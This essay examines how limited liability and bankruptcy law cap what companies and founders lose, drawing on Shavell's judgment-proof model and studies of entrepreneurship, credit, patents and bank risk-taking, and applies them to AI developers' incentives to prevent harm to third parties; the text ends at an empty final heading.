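# Limited liability, bankruptcy and risk-taking by AI developers

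## How the law limits what a failed company pays

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but not their other property. Bankruptcy law also lets debtors who cannot pay stop owing. Together these rules cap what people can lose when a business fails, which encourages them to start and fund businesses that might fail. But people who can lose only what they own have too little reason to prevent an accident that would cost others more than that, a problem economists have modelled since the 1980s. This problem matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if their systems could cause more harm than the companies could pay for.

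### What creditors cannot take

Under limited liability, someone who pays $100 for stock can lose that $100 but no more, however much the company owes (Easterbrook and Fischel, *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, 1985). Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless their own conduct makes them liable or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise (Delaware Code, *General Corporation Law*).

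It is somewhat unclear whether the word "debts" covers damages for accidents. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) notes that state statutes are often silent or ambiguous on this, although American practice has shielded shareholders from such damages for more than a century. A tort is a wrong, such as a careless accident, for which the victim can sue. Delaware's statute on limited liability companies, a newer and more flexible kind of firm, explicitly shields owners from the firm's debts "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise" (Justia, *Liability to 3rd parties*, 2012).

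Courts occasionally disregard limited liability and make shareholders pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Easterbrook and Fischel compare it to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled", though they find some economic sense in it. Almost all the cases they know of involve either a company whose few owners also run it or a parent company and its subsidiary. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study by the law professor Robert Thompson, who found that courts never pierced the veil to reach shareholders of a publicly traded company.

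Discharge in bankruptcy cancels debts that the debtor cannot pay. A baker who owes $200,000 when her shop fails can hand over what the law lets creditors take and owe nothing more. In a liquidation, discharge usually takes about four months, according to *Discharge in Bankruptcy*, the federal judiciary's public guide. Individuals still owe some debts afterwards, including damages for wilful and malicious injury and for injuries they caused by driving drunk. The common exceptions do not include damages for accidents caused by carelessness alone. Easterbrook and Fischel cite *Ohio v. Kovacs*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, as showing that a polluter can discharge even a duty to clean up toxic waste.

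A company that liquidates in bankruptcy gets no discharge of its debts and doesn't need one, because it stops existing once its assets are gone, as the American Bankruptcy Institute explains. Creditors who are still unpaid then have nobody to collect from. A company that reorganises can repay part of what it owes, discharge other debts and keep trading, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Process*.

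An exemption is property that a bankrupt person may keep from creditors. For example, in a state that exempts $100,000 of home value, a person whose house is worth $80,000 more than the mortgage keeps the house. Most states cap the exempt value of a home, and Hansmann and Kraakman add that courts have put pension savings out of reach of people suing for damages. A company's founders can claim exemptions, though the company cannot. Banks often make the owners of a small company guarantee its loans personally, so limited liability does not protect them from the bank. Their only remaining protection is discharge and exemptions.

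Discharge is meant to give debtors a fresh start. In *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934), the Supreme Court spoke of giving the "honest but unfortunate debtor" a new opportunity in life. Limited liability has a more commercial purpose. Easterbrook and Fischel explain that investors who can lose only their stake need not watch the managers closely or check whether their fellow shareholders are rich enough to help pay the company's debts. They can also spread their savings over many companies. Without limited liability, this would increase their risk, because each extra shareholding would expose everything they own. And because no single failure ruins an investor, managers can take on a project that will probably fail but whose average payoff makes it worth trying, such as a new product.

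Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, finds the efficiency arguments for limited liability unpersuasive and calls it a subsidy that encourages business investment at the expense of creditors. Whether that description is fair depends a good deal on the type of creditor.

### Lenders can charge for the risk, accident victims cannot

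A bank knows that a borrower may fail and that the law will then forgive the loan, so it charges for that risk. If it expects one borrower in twenty to fail and repay nothing, it can break even by charging all twenty about 5.3% extra. It can also refuse the loan, take a building as security, or limit risky conduct in the contract. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that such creditors receive their compensation in advance, and that the company therefore pays for its freedom to take risks. Hansmann and Kraakman want to abolish limited liability for accidents, but they agree about loans and would keep the rule there.

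Someone who lives beside a chemical plant has no occasion, before an explosion, to examine the plant's balance sheet or demand a fee for the risk that its owner will be unable to pay them. Harm to people who have no contract with the company, and so could not bargain over the risk, is called third-party harm. The owners alone decide how much property to expose to such claims. Forgiving a loan therefore changes the price of credit and the number of people willing to borrow, whereas forgiving damages removes part of the cost of an accident from the company's calculations, and no price rises to put it back. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend limited liability, call this a real cost.

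The order of payment in bankruptcy further reduces what victims receive. Secured lenders are paid first, and accident victims share what remains with the ordinary unsecured creditors. Each dollar that a company borrows against its assets therefore leaves one dollar less for victims. Owners can also close the company and take the money out before anyone sues. State law commonly holds shareholders liable for only three to five years after that, and some diseases take far longer to appear.

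Customers and employees fall somewhere between the bank and the neighbour. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether the injured person could have judged the risk beforehand and refused to deal with the company. A firm that licenses an AI model can negotiate over who pays for its errors, but a hospital has no such opportunity before a criminal uses the same model to steal its records.

Scholars dispute how much harm goes uncompensated. Schley, who defends limited liability, asks where all the uncompensated victims are and calls the issue a "phantom problem", arguing that insurers and others stop companies from shifting their costs. Hansmann and Kraakman point to a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that small firms multiplied faster in hazardous industries than elsewhere between 1967 and 1980 and attributed this to efforts to avoid liability. This evidence is suggestive but not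 conclusive, because Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of large ones. A lack of uncompensated victims, however, is weak evidence about accidents that are both rare and enormous, which would probably have few past victims even if the danger were real.

Easterbrook and Fischel also defend limited liability on the ground that it has survived. Companies could offer creditors their shareholders' personal guarantees if creditors valued them enough. Small companies often do this, but large ones do not. This is evidence only about shareholders and lenders. It does not show whether limited liability is a good rule for anyone else, such as accident victims, who had no part in the bargain.

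For accidents, Hansmann and Kraakman would replace limited liability with liability in proportion to shareholding, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the damages that the company could not pay. They concede that shareholders' own bankruptcies would still limit what victims could recover, and that people with little to lose might buy up dangerous businesses. Verstein, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, blames the states, which compete for incorporation fees and gain by extending limited liability even when victims bear the losses. He would make each state liable for the companies it charters. According to The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (2025), states could then protect themselves by requiring insurance or a capital buffer, moving accident victims up the order of payment, or billing shareholders.

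### Shavell's model

The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell studied parties who are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay in full the damages a court might award and so are indifferent to the part they cannot pay. He observed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings a liability of $30,000.

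The model starts with what would be best for everyone. Let *x* be care, that is, what a party spends or does to make an accident less likely, in dollars. Let *p(x)* be the probability of the accident, which falls as care rises, though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Let *h* be the harm if the accident happens. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

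*x + p(x)h*

The best level of care minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Each dollar spent before that point prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and each dollar spent after it prevents less.

Now suppose that the law imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused, however careful one was. A party with assets *y* pays the harm or everything it has, whichever is smaller. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the cost to a party that is neutral towards risk as

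*x + p(x)·min(y, h)*

If *y* is at least *h*, the two expressions are the same and the party's interest matches society's. If *y* is smaller, the party counts only *y* dollars of damage instead of the full *h*. It therefore stops adding care too soon, when another dollar spent would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. The fewer its assets, the sooner it stops, and in the 1986 version a party with very little takes no care at all.

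A second error concerns the activity level, meaning whether and how much a party engages in the risky activity. A party should go ahead only if its gain exceeds the cost of care plus all the expected harm, but it will go ahead whenever its gain exceeds the cost of care plus the share of the harm it expects to pay. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also be a mistake for it to build the plant at all. Forcing the utility to take proper precautions would not correct this second error, because the utility would still pay only part of the cost of the accidents that precautions fail to prevent.

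### An invented example

These figures are made up to show how large the gap can be. An AI developer has $20 billion of assets that a court could take, and its system has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to third parties. A safety measure costing $400 million a year would cut that chance to 1%.

| Yearly cost | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| To society (measure plus expected harm) | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
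| To the developer (measure plus expected damages) | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

Reducing the probability of disaster by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society (1% of $100 billion), more than the measure's $400 million cost. It is worth only $200 million to the developer (1% of $20 billion), so a developer that considered only its own money would refuse the measure. Under strict liability, the measure pays for itself only if the developer has at least $40 billion at stake, since 1% of that is $400 million. That is less than half the possible harm, so the developer can make the right choice about this measure without being able to pay for the whole disaster, though a costlier measure would require more at stake.

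Debt reduces how much shareholders gain from preventing an accident. If lenders held security over $15 billion of the developer's assets, its shareholders would have only $5 billion left to lose in an accident, and the measure would be worth $50 million to them.

The same developer also launches products that do more expected harm than good. Suppose a new product brings in $1 billion a year before any accident costs and carries the risk described above. Without the safety measure, the developer expects to pay $400 million a year in damages, so it expects a profit of $600 million, but the expected harm to society is $2 billion a year. Even with the measure, the total cost is $1.4 billion a year, which is more than the product brings in, so it should not be launched.

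### Negligence, and the case of too much care

Under negligence, a party is liable for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem reduces care less under this rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, taking more care only makes it less likely that the party will have to pay, whereas a party that takes the care required under negligence owes nothing even if an accident happens. The last bit of care needed to meet the legal standard therefore sharply reduces what the party can expect to pay.

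Suppose courts treat the $400 million measure as the care the law requires of the invented developer. Adopting it would remove the developer's legal risk, which is otherwise a 2% chance each year of losing everything. Skipping it therefore has an expected yearly cost of 2% of the developer's assets, so the measure pays for itself once those assets exceed $20 billion, half the $40 billion needed under strict liability. The developer has exactly $20 billion, so it would be indifferent.

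Under a negligence rule, however, a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that its care did not prevent, so it has no reason to count that harm when it decides whether to launch. With the measure in place, the product earns $1 billion and costs its maker $400 million, so the maker gains $600 million while society is $400 million worse off. Shavell notes that this problem arises even when a party can pay every claim, although having few assets makes it worse. His result also assumes that courts set the required care at the best level, which is easier for a railway crossing than for a new technology.

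A company with few assets can also take too much care. Shavell treated care as effort, such as paying attention at the wheel, which doesn't reduce a party's assets. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, treated care as spending and showed that under strict liability a party that might go bankrupt can take either too little care or too much. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why it can take too much. Each dollar a company spends on safety leaves one dollar less for victims to take if an accident then bankrupts it. If the accident has probability *p*, a dollar of care therefore costs the company only *1 − p* dollars on average.

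A company with a 30% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it in effect gets a 30% discount on safety, because after an accident that money would have gone to the victims. In Miceli and Segerson's model, the poorest companies still take too little care. Companies with more assets take more care and may take too much, while those that can pay damages in full take the best amount. Under a negligence rule, companies don't take too much care, because meeting the legal standard already frees them from liability.

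The discount is tiny for rare catastrophes, as Shavell pointed out in 2005. In the invented example, it lowers the stake at which the developer would adopt the measure under strict liability from $40 billion to $39.6 billion. Beard's exception is sound and probably matters for businesses with frequent accidents, but it offers little reassurance about a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster.

### From the model to real companies

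In Shavell's analysis, a single person both decides and pays. In a large company, managers make the decisions and shareholders lose the money, which may make such companies more careful than the formula predicts. Easterbrook and Fischel observe that shareholders can spread their savings over many firms but managers cannot do the same with their careers, so managers have their own reasons to fear bankruptcy. Partly for this reason, some companies buy more insurance than their capital would seem to justify. The effect is weaker in a subsidiary, whose managers often also hold posts in the parent company and keep them if the subsidiary fails. It is also weak for harms that take years to appear. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that a manager thinks much about a claim that might bankrupt the firm in ten or twenty years, except to the extent that it lowers the share price today.

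The model also takes a company's assets, *y*, as given, but real owners can choose them. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste companies that put their dangerous operations into separate subsidiaries, and chemical companies that split up or shrank. Courts could respond by treating each group as one company, but Easterbrook and Fischel warn of a perverse result. In their example, if a taxi firm with a hundred cabs were liable for all of them as one company, independent owners with one cab each would gain a cost advantage, and small firms tend to carry less insurance.

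The same reform can also have different effects on how much care firms take and on how many firms take part in a risky activity. In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum asset requirement keeps the poorest parties out and leaves the care of the others unchanged. Compulsory insurance can improve decisions about whether to take part, but it can weaken care if the insurer cannot see what precautions its customer takes. A fall in accidents after a change in the law might therefore mean that firms became safer, or only that there were fewer of them. Anyone judging such a change has to examine the number of risky ventures and the care they took separately.

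## Forgiving bankruptcy law and the founding of businesses

Most of the evidence on how bankruptcy law affects the number of risky ventures comes from studies of small businesses and the personal bankruptcy of their owners. More people start businesses after a country stops holding failed founders to their debts for life, but lenders respond by lending less or charging more. In the United States, where the law was already forgiving, the smallest firms seem to have lost more than they gained when states protected debtors further.

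### How a founder's house comes to back the firm's debts

The owner of an unincorporated business owes its debts personally. If a plumber who never set up a company cannot pay his suppliers, they can pursue his savings and his house until he files for bankruptcy. *Personal Bankruptcy and the Level of Entrepreneurial Activity* (Fan and White, 2002) cites an estimate that 20% of American personal bankruptcy filings list business debts.

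Many founders who do set up a company are in much the same position, because they guarantee its loans or borrow in their own name and put the money in. In a large survey of American start-ups, 44% of owners of limited liability firms had borrowed personally to finance the business (Cerqueiro and Penas, 2014, *How does personal bankruptcy law affect start-ups?*). Some famous companies began this way. Walt Disney borrowed against his insurance to pay for the first Mickey Mouse cartoon, and the founder of the clothing company Lululemon borrowed against his home (Cumming, Morck and colleagues, 2024, *Personal Bankruptcy Law and Innovation around the World*).

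Most Americans who go bankrupt file under Chapter 7 of the federal bankruptcy code. They give up any assets that exemptions don't protect and keep all their future earnings. Congress lets the states set the exemptions, which vary widely. White (2006) counted four states with no homestead exemption (the exemption for a home) and 13 others that protected $10,000 or less. Massachusetts and Minnesota protected $500,000, and some states protected a home of any value.

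### Exemptions as insurance

Fan and White treat a bankruptcy exemption as partial insurance against business failure. Suppose a founder owes a bank $110,000, and after her shop fails, everything she owns is worth $150,000. In a state with no exemption, she pays the bank and keeps $40,000. In a state that exempts $100,000, she does better by filing for bankruptcy, because she keeps $100,000 and the bank gets only $50,000. If the shop had succeeded, she would have repaid the bank in either state, so the exemption gives her an extra $60,000 only if the shop fails.

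The bank bears that loss first and then passes it on to its borrowers. If one borrower in ten fails in this way, the bank has to collect about $6,700 more from each of the nine who succeed. Someone who dislikes risk will give up $6,700 if the business succeeds to have $60,000 more if it fails. Fan and White show that if filing costs nothing and loans remain available, a higher exemption always makes starting a business more attractive to such a person.

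Either condition can fail. Filing for bankruptcy has costs, and higher exemptions lead to more filings, so past some point the insurance can cost more than it is worth. Lenders also can't keep raising interest rates, because higher rates give more borrowers a reason to file. In Fan and White's numerical example, where borrowers expect to end up with property worth about twice the loan, lending stops once the exemption exceeds 90% of the loan because no interest rate covers the lender's losses.

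Fan and White compared households across the United States and found that those in states with unlimited exemptions were 35% more likely to own a business than those in states with low exemptions. Households in high-exemption states were also more likely to start a business and to own an incorporated rather than an unincorporated one.

Another of the study's results makes the 35% harder to interpret. According to NBER's summary, *Rules Change Entrepreneurial Activity* (2003), families who rent their homes were 29% more likely to own a business in high-exemption states. Renters have no home equity to protect. They might benefit from other exemptions, or buy a house with their savings before filing, but states with generous exemptions may also suit small businesses for unrelated reasons. If renters serve as a rough comparison group, the homestead exemption itself explains only a small part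 of the 35%.

### Countries that began to cancel debts

A bankrupt founder keeps the property that exemptions protect, but she also needs a discharge to start another business, because without one her old creditors can claim much of what she earns for the rest of her life. American law has long given small business owners an immediate discharge, but several European countries gave none until recently.

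Armour and Cumming (2008), in *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship*, compared 15 countries in Europe and North America from 1990 to 2005. For each country and year they recorded how long a bankrupt person had to wait for discharge, using the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old where the law offered no discharge. They estimated how self-employment changed when the wait changed, controlling for economic growth, share prices, taxes and permanent differences between countries. These permanent differences are large. Italy and Spain, for example, offered no discharge in those years and still had unusually high self-employment, which Armour and Cumming attribute to farming and to labour laws that exempt small firms.

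One study found that when the wait for a bankrupt person's debts to be discharged fell by ten years, self-employment rose by about 1%. Moving from Italy's rules to America's would raise it by an estimated 3.9%. At the end of 1998 the Netherlands introduced discharge after three years, and in 1999 Germany introduced it after seven. The estimate implies that these changes raised self-employment by 4.3% in the Netherlands and 4.5% in Germany. In both countries that is about two more self-employed people per thousand inhabitants, a real but modest effect.

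The estimate depends mainly on the countries that introduced discharge, because countries without it score nearly 40 years and most others far less. It is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of shortening an existing wait. It also became less robust when Armour and Cumming corrected for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last. Causation could also run the other way, because a country with many business owners has a stronger lobby for lenient laws. Comparing countries before and after their reforms reduces this concern but does not remove it.

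Armour and Cumming also studied the minimum capital that some countries require to form a limited company, which is a small asset requirement. They found that cutting it by €7,500, as France did in 2002, was associated with a rise in self-employment equal to about 3% of the sample average. Harsh bankruptcy law deterred more people where the required capital was high. Even a modest requirement seems to keep some people from starting a business.

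Self-employment is a crude measure of entrepreneurship, however. It includes engineers who lose their jobs and then do the same work on contract, as well as roadside tea sellers. Cumming and colleagues point out that Niger has the highest rate in the world, at 95%. A more forgiving law might persuade some unemployed people to work for themselves instead of accepting a lower wage, which would raise the self-employment rate without producing many new ventures.

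Fossen (2011), in *Personal Bankruptcy Law, Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, used household data to study who responded to Germany's reform. Wealthy people gain little from discharge, because they would still lose their wealth in bankruptcy. They are also little affected if lenders charge more for credit, because they can offer security. The reform should therefore matter most to less wealthy people, who lose less if they fail but may pay more to borrow. Fossen found that the first effect was larger, so the reform encouraged less wealthy people to start businesses.

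### Lenders lend less

Forgiving bankruptcy law may, however, make it harder for small firms to borrow. Berkowitz and White (2004), in *Bankruptcy and small firms’ access to credit*, found that lenders refused small firms more often in US states with unlimited homestead exemptions than in states with low ones. Loans in the states with unlimited exemptions were also smaller and carried higher interest rates. As with the 35% figure, other differences between the states might explain some of this.

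Cerqueiro and Penas avoided that problem by studying changes in the law. Many states raised their exemptions at different times between 2005 and 2009, eighteen of them by at least $25,000 and six by at least $100,000. Using annual surveys of 4,928 firms that opened in 2004, they compared the change in firms' finances after their state raised its exemption with the change at firms in states that were not changing their exemptions at the time.

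Cerqueiro and Penas also sorted the owners by wealth. The old exemptions already covered most of what owners with less than $50,000 had, so higher exemptions should not have affected them, and the study found no significant effect. For owners with between $50,000 and $250,000, the new exemptions often covered everything that a lender could previously have seized, so the personal credit flowing into their firms fell by about 6% for each $10,000 rise in the exemption. Their firms also employed fewer people, earned less per worker and failed more often. Credit in the firm's own name did not change, which makes it less likely that a local downturn caused these results.

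Owners with more than $250,000 still had property that lenders could seize. Their credit card limits rose and they hired more people, but their firms performed no better. Higher exemptions therefore seem to have shifted credit from moderately well-off founders to richer ones. In the published version, Cerqueiro and Penas (2017) call the group that lost credit "mid-wealth", a better name than the working paper's "low wealth".

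The survey did not ask about wealth until 2008, so Cerqueiro and Penas estimated it for owners whose firms had closed by then. The results were similar when they used only reported wealth or only estimated wealth. A more important limitation is that every firm in the survey had already opened, so they could not observe people whom a higher exemption encouraged to start a business, or those who gave up because they could not get a loan.

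Cole, Damm and colleagues (2025), in *It's not (only) personal, it's business*, came closer to measuring the overall effect. They studied 70 increases in homestead exemptions between 2006 and 2018, comparing places on either side of state borders to isolate the effect. Banks' new lending to small businesses fell by 1–2%, or roughly $4 billion to $7 billion over the period, and online lenders and the federal Small Business Administration did not make up for the decline. The number of business establishments and jobs fell among the smallest firms but did not change among medium-sized and large ones. This is probably better evidence than Fan and White's on the effect of raising an exemption, because places on either side of a border are likely to have more in common than whole states do.

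Credit also tightened after reforms outside the United States. In *Personal Bankruptcy Reform and Credit Markets*, a Bank of Israel study, Berzani, Stein and Walter (2026) followed 13 European countries and Israel from 2001 to 2020. They scored each country's personal bankruptcy law from 0 to 2, with higher scores for more lenient rules on matters such as cost, discharge and stigma. The average score rose from 0.50 to 1.22 over the period. After a lenient reform, bankruptcy filings rose for three or four years and then fell back towards their old level, while household credit grew more slowly for at least five years.

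Berzani and colleagues did not measure loans to companies or the founding of businesses, although founders who borrow in their own name probably use many of the same lenders. The 2008 financial crisis also falls in the middle of their data, and it hit credit especially hard in Greece and Ireland, which both reformed their laws soon afterwards. Berzani and colleagues adjust for this, but it is hard to do so completely. Their most useful finding for lawmakers may be that stigma and complicated procedures mainly affected whether people filed, while the terms of discharge had a significant effect on lending. A government might therefore be able to make bankruptcy simpler and less shameful without reducing credit as much as more generous discharge would.

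The studies that found more entrepreneurs and those that found less credit do not necessarily conflict. Introducing discharge in a country where failure meant debt for life is a large change. Raising a homestead exemption from $200,000 to $300,000, as Rhode Island did in 2006, matters mainly to homeowners with substantial equity, who could already get a discharge. Armour and Cumming cite an American study by Georgellis and Wall that found a similar pattern, in which the lenders' response outweighed the insurance when exemptions rose a little, and the insurance mattered more when they rose a lot. This does not fit perfectly with Fan and White's numerical example, in which lending stops when exemptions are high, so the point at which more forgiveness starts to reduce the number of businesses remains unclear.

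### Patents after bankruptcy reforms

Some economists have counted patents instead of businesses, since a patent is better evidence of a new idea than a change in someone's employment status. Cumming and colleagues studied patents that companies from 33 countries filed in the United States between 1990 and 2002. During that time, nine of the countries made it easier for individuals to have their debts discharged. Companies file almost all patents, but founders often personally guarantee the debts of young companies. Cumming and colleagues therefore excluded 789 companies that already held many patents, reasoning that such companies can borrow without personal guarantees.

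Acharya and Subramanian (2008), in *Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation*, studied how corporate bankruptcy law affects innovation. Where the law favours creditors, they take control of a company that cannot pay its debts, and may sell it off even when it would be worth more if it kept operating. A company working on risky new technology is more exposed to this than one that makes a familiar product, so Acharya and Subramanian expected strong creditor rights to discourage innovation. They tested this on US patents granted to foreign companies between 1978 and 2002.

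| Change in the law | Patents | Later citations of those patents | Companies filing patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier personal discharge (Cumming and colleagues) | +27.6% | +33.5% | +24.1% (first-time filers) |
| Weaker creditor rights over companies (Acharya and Subramanian) | +10.7% | +15.4% | +9.2% |
| Stronger creditor rights over companies (Acharya and Subramanian) | −9.7% | −13.3% | −8.4% |

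Each figure compares countries that changed their law with countries that did not. Cumming and colleagues found no comparable increase among the 789 established companies after the reforms, which supports their view that the gain came through founders' personal debts. Acharya and Subramanian found that the effect did not appear until two years after a change, which makes it less likely that a boom in innovation prompted the reforms. They also found that innovative industries in the G7 countries relied less on debt where creditors had stronger rights. Companies can therefore avoid part of the problem by raising money from shareholders.

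American exemptions again had the opposite effect. Cerqueiro, Hegde and colleagues (2016), in *Debtor Rights, Credit Supply, and Innovation*, found that small firms produced fewer patents where state law protected debtors more. The patents' average quality and the variation in their quality also fell, which suggests that firms experimented less. They link these declines to scarcer outside finance. The reforms that Cumming and colleagues studied gave debtors easier access to discharge, which American debtors already had, so the difference between introducing forgiveness and adding to it may explain the contrasting results here too. Other differences between the studies could also matter, and no one has tested the explanation directly.

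### Better ventures or worse ones

A forgiving bankruptcy law may attract founders with weak projects. When failure is ruinous, a founder who applies for a loan gives the bank some evidence that she believes in her idea, and a forgiving law makes that evidence less reliable. Armour and Cumming set out this argument but find it more realistic that founders often cannot know whether an idea is good until they try it, and that those who try under harsh laws tend to be the ones who most underestimate the chance of failure. A more lenient law would then attract more cautious people, whose ideas are no worse, and let people who have failed once try again. They had no data on the quality of projects, so they could not determine which argument is right.

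*Failure Is an Option* (Eberhart, Eesley and Eisenhardt, 2017) uses ten years of data to study a reform that drastically relaxed Japan's bankruptcy rules. Bankruptcies and new firms both became more common after the reform. It had a disproportionate effect on people with superior skills and connections, whom the paper calls elite individuals, and the firms they founded were more likely than others to grow fast. Their strong response makes sense, since such people can usually find good jobs elsewhere and may have the most to lose from a public failure.

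The patent figures in the table suggest the same thing. After personal bankruptcy became more forgiving, citations rose by more than patents did, so citations per patent rose by roughly 5%. The same calculation gives about 4% for weaker creditor rights. These figures are rough, but they give no sign that the additional inventions were poor. The findings from the United States are different. Cerqueiro and Penas found that richer founders hired more people after exemptions rose, but their firms did not perform better. Cerqueiro, Hegde and colleagues found that patents got worse. Relaxing a harsh law therefore seems to have attracted ventures at least as good as the existing ones, but raising protection in an already lenient system may not have done so.

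### AI start-ups, deployers and the largest developers

A founder who raises money by selling shares does not have to repay it if the company fails. She loses the time she put in and the salary she could have earned elsewhere, but her investors have no claim on her house, so discharge and exemptions make little difference to her. A change in personal bankruptcy law would therefore hardly affect someone deciding whether to found a frontier AI developer with investors' money. It would affect managers of a large established developer even less, because such a company can borrow in its own name, and Cerqueiro and Penas found no effect of exemptions on that kind of credit.

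The findings apply better to small companies that use other companies' models. Two people might license a model, adapt it to screen job applications, and pay for the work with credit cards and a bank loan that they guarantee personally. If they have moderate wealth and live in the United States, a higher exemption would probably make it harder for them to borrow. If they live in a country that has just introduced discharge, they are more likely to start the firm.

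The law on company bankruptcy matters more for a larger developer that borrows heavily. Lin studied its effect on AI in *Efficient Bankruptcy, Bargaining Power, and AI Innovation*. In 2005 Congress made bankruptcy more expensive for consumers, and filings in the bankruptcy courts fell by nearly 40% the next year. Companies use the same courts, so their cases could move faster, especially in districts where consumer cases had taken up most of the judges' time. Lin found that moderately distressed companies in those districts hired more AI workers than comparable companies and produced more AI patents, which later patents cited more often. The increase in their patents of all kinds was not statistically significant.

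Lin's explanation is that a company can threaten bankruptcy more credibly when the courts are quick. Lenders who want to avoid court then accept less money or wait longer for it, and the company can take more risks. The reform made courts faster without making the law more lenient, and it made the law harsher for individuals. Some of the estimates also look too large to take literally. Lin estimates that moderately greater relief from consumer cases led to 2.1 more debt renegotiations per distressed company each year, compared with a sample average of 0.53. That estimate rests on only 267 observations. The result on AI patents uses more data but comes from a single study.

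Lin also assumes that AI innovation benefits people outside the company, so that encouraging it is good for society. This is reasonable for many uses of AI. But if a system could also harm people outside the company, the same increase in risk-taking would put them in more danger. These economists measured new businesses, jobs, loans, bankruptcies and patents, but none of them counted accidents, injuries or other harm to third parties. A company can do well on everything they measured while endangering strangers.

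Lenders charge more when exemptions rise, which limits how much founders gain. Fan and White count court judgments for accidents among the debts whose interest rate does not respond in this way. In their model, when the rate stays fixed and credit remains available, a higher exemption always makes owning a business more attractive. This suggests that the limit found in studies of credit is missing for harm to third parties, and that it is weakest for ventures that need little borrowed money and could do a lot of damage.

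Germany's reform especially encouraged less wealthy people to start businesses, and they are the most likely to be judgment-proof. If a similar reform led more people of modest means to deploy AI systems, it would add some useful firms, but also some whose owners had too little at stake to take proper care.

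## Banks and polluting factories after owners' liability changed

Unlike the research on founders, studies of American banks and factories come close to measuring harm to outsiders, because they compare bank failures and pounds of toxic waste under different rules about who had to pay. In both industries, people mostly took more risk when they had less to lose, though the evidence on banks is more mixed. Most of the studies use natural experiments, in which the law treats some people differently from similar people elsewhere.

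### Bankers' wedding dates

Under traditional common law, a husband controlled most of the property his wife brought to the marriage, so his creditors could often claim it. American states gradually passed married women's property laws, which kept a wife's property separate. In New England after the Civil War, these laws protected the households of newly married bankers but not those of bankers who had married earlier. Two men could therefore run similar banks while only one risked losing his wife's inheritance to creditors if his bank failed.

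*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a law took effect. Banks whose managers had married afterward borrowed more relative to their capital. They also made riskier loans and more fraudulent ones. During the Long Depression, which lasted from 1873 to 1878, their capital and deposits shrank more than those of the other banks.

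Bankers who married later were presumably younger on average, which might explain some of their risk-taking. But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability fell most, which is harder to explain by age. Wedding dates also have little to do with banking, so this is probably the cleanest evidence that a manager's personal liability affects the risks a company takes.

The better-protected managers were also slower to admit losses, even though a banker who could lose his family's property might seem to have more reason to hide them. Hiding a loss mainly buys time for a gamble to pay off, and the gamble is more attractive to someone who will not bear all the losses if it fails.

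### Shareholders who could lose their stake twice

A bank's failure could cost its managers more than their shares because most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, a shareholder lost the stake and could owe as much again. Someone with a share whose face value, or par value, was $100 might have to pay up to another $100 towards what the bank owed depositors and other creditors. Congress imposed the rule on national banks in the 1860s. By 1929, 38 states had it or something stricter for the banks they chartered, according to Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*

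Between 1865 and 1934, the federal authorities collected $68.4 million from shareholders of failed national banks, which covered 28.3% of the creditors' losses. Shareholders could not easily avoid liability by selling their shares. Those who sold after the bank got into trouble remained liable, and in some states a seller stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay.

Double liability matters most when a bank is already in difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's shares have a par value of $6 million but losses have reduced its capital to $1 million. The bank can make a loan that is equally likely to gain $6 million or lose $8 million, an average loss of $1 million. With ordinary limited liability, the shareholders either gain $6 million or lose their last $1 million, so the loan makes them $2.5 million better off on average. If it goes bad, the depositors bear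 the other $7 million of the loss. Economists call such a bet gambling for resurrection. With double liability, the shareholders would lose $7 million if the loan went bad, their last $1 million plus the $6 million par value of their shares. They would be $0.5 million worse off on average, so they should refuse the loan.

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) examined a small sample of 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the values of their shares and assets fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into risky assets when their own capital fell, which is when gambling becomes tempting.

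Mitchener and Richardson compared states from 1910 to 1955, as legislatures adopted and then repealed extra liability for bank shareholders. Under this rule, banks borrowed less and made fewer loans per dollar of capital, so they could survive larger losses. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) also found less risk-taking under double liability. In normal times, fewer banks failed in double-liability states than in states with ordinary limited liability, but in general crises, especially in 1930, more did.

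### Bank failures in the Depression

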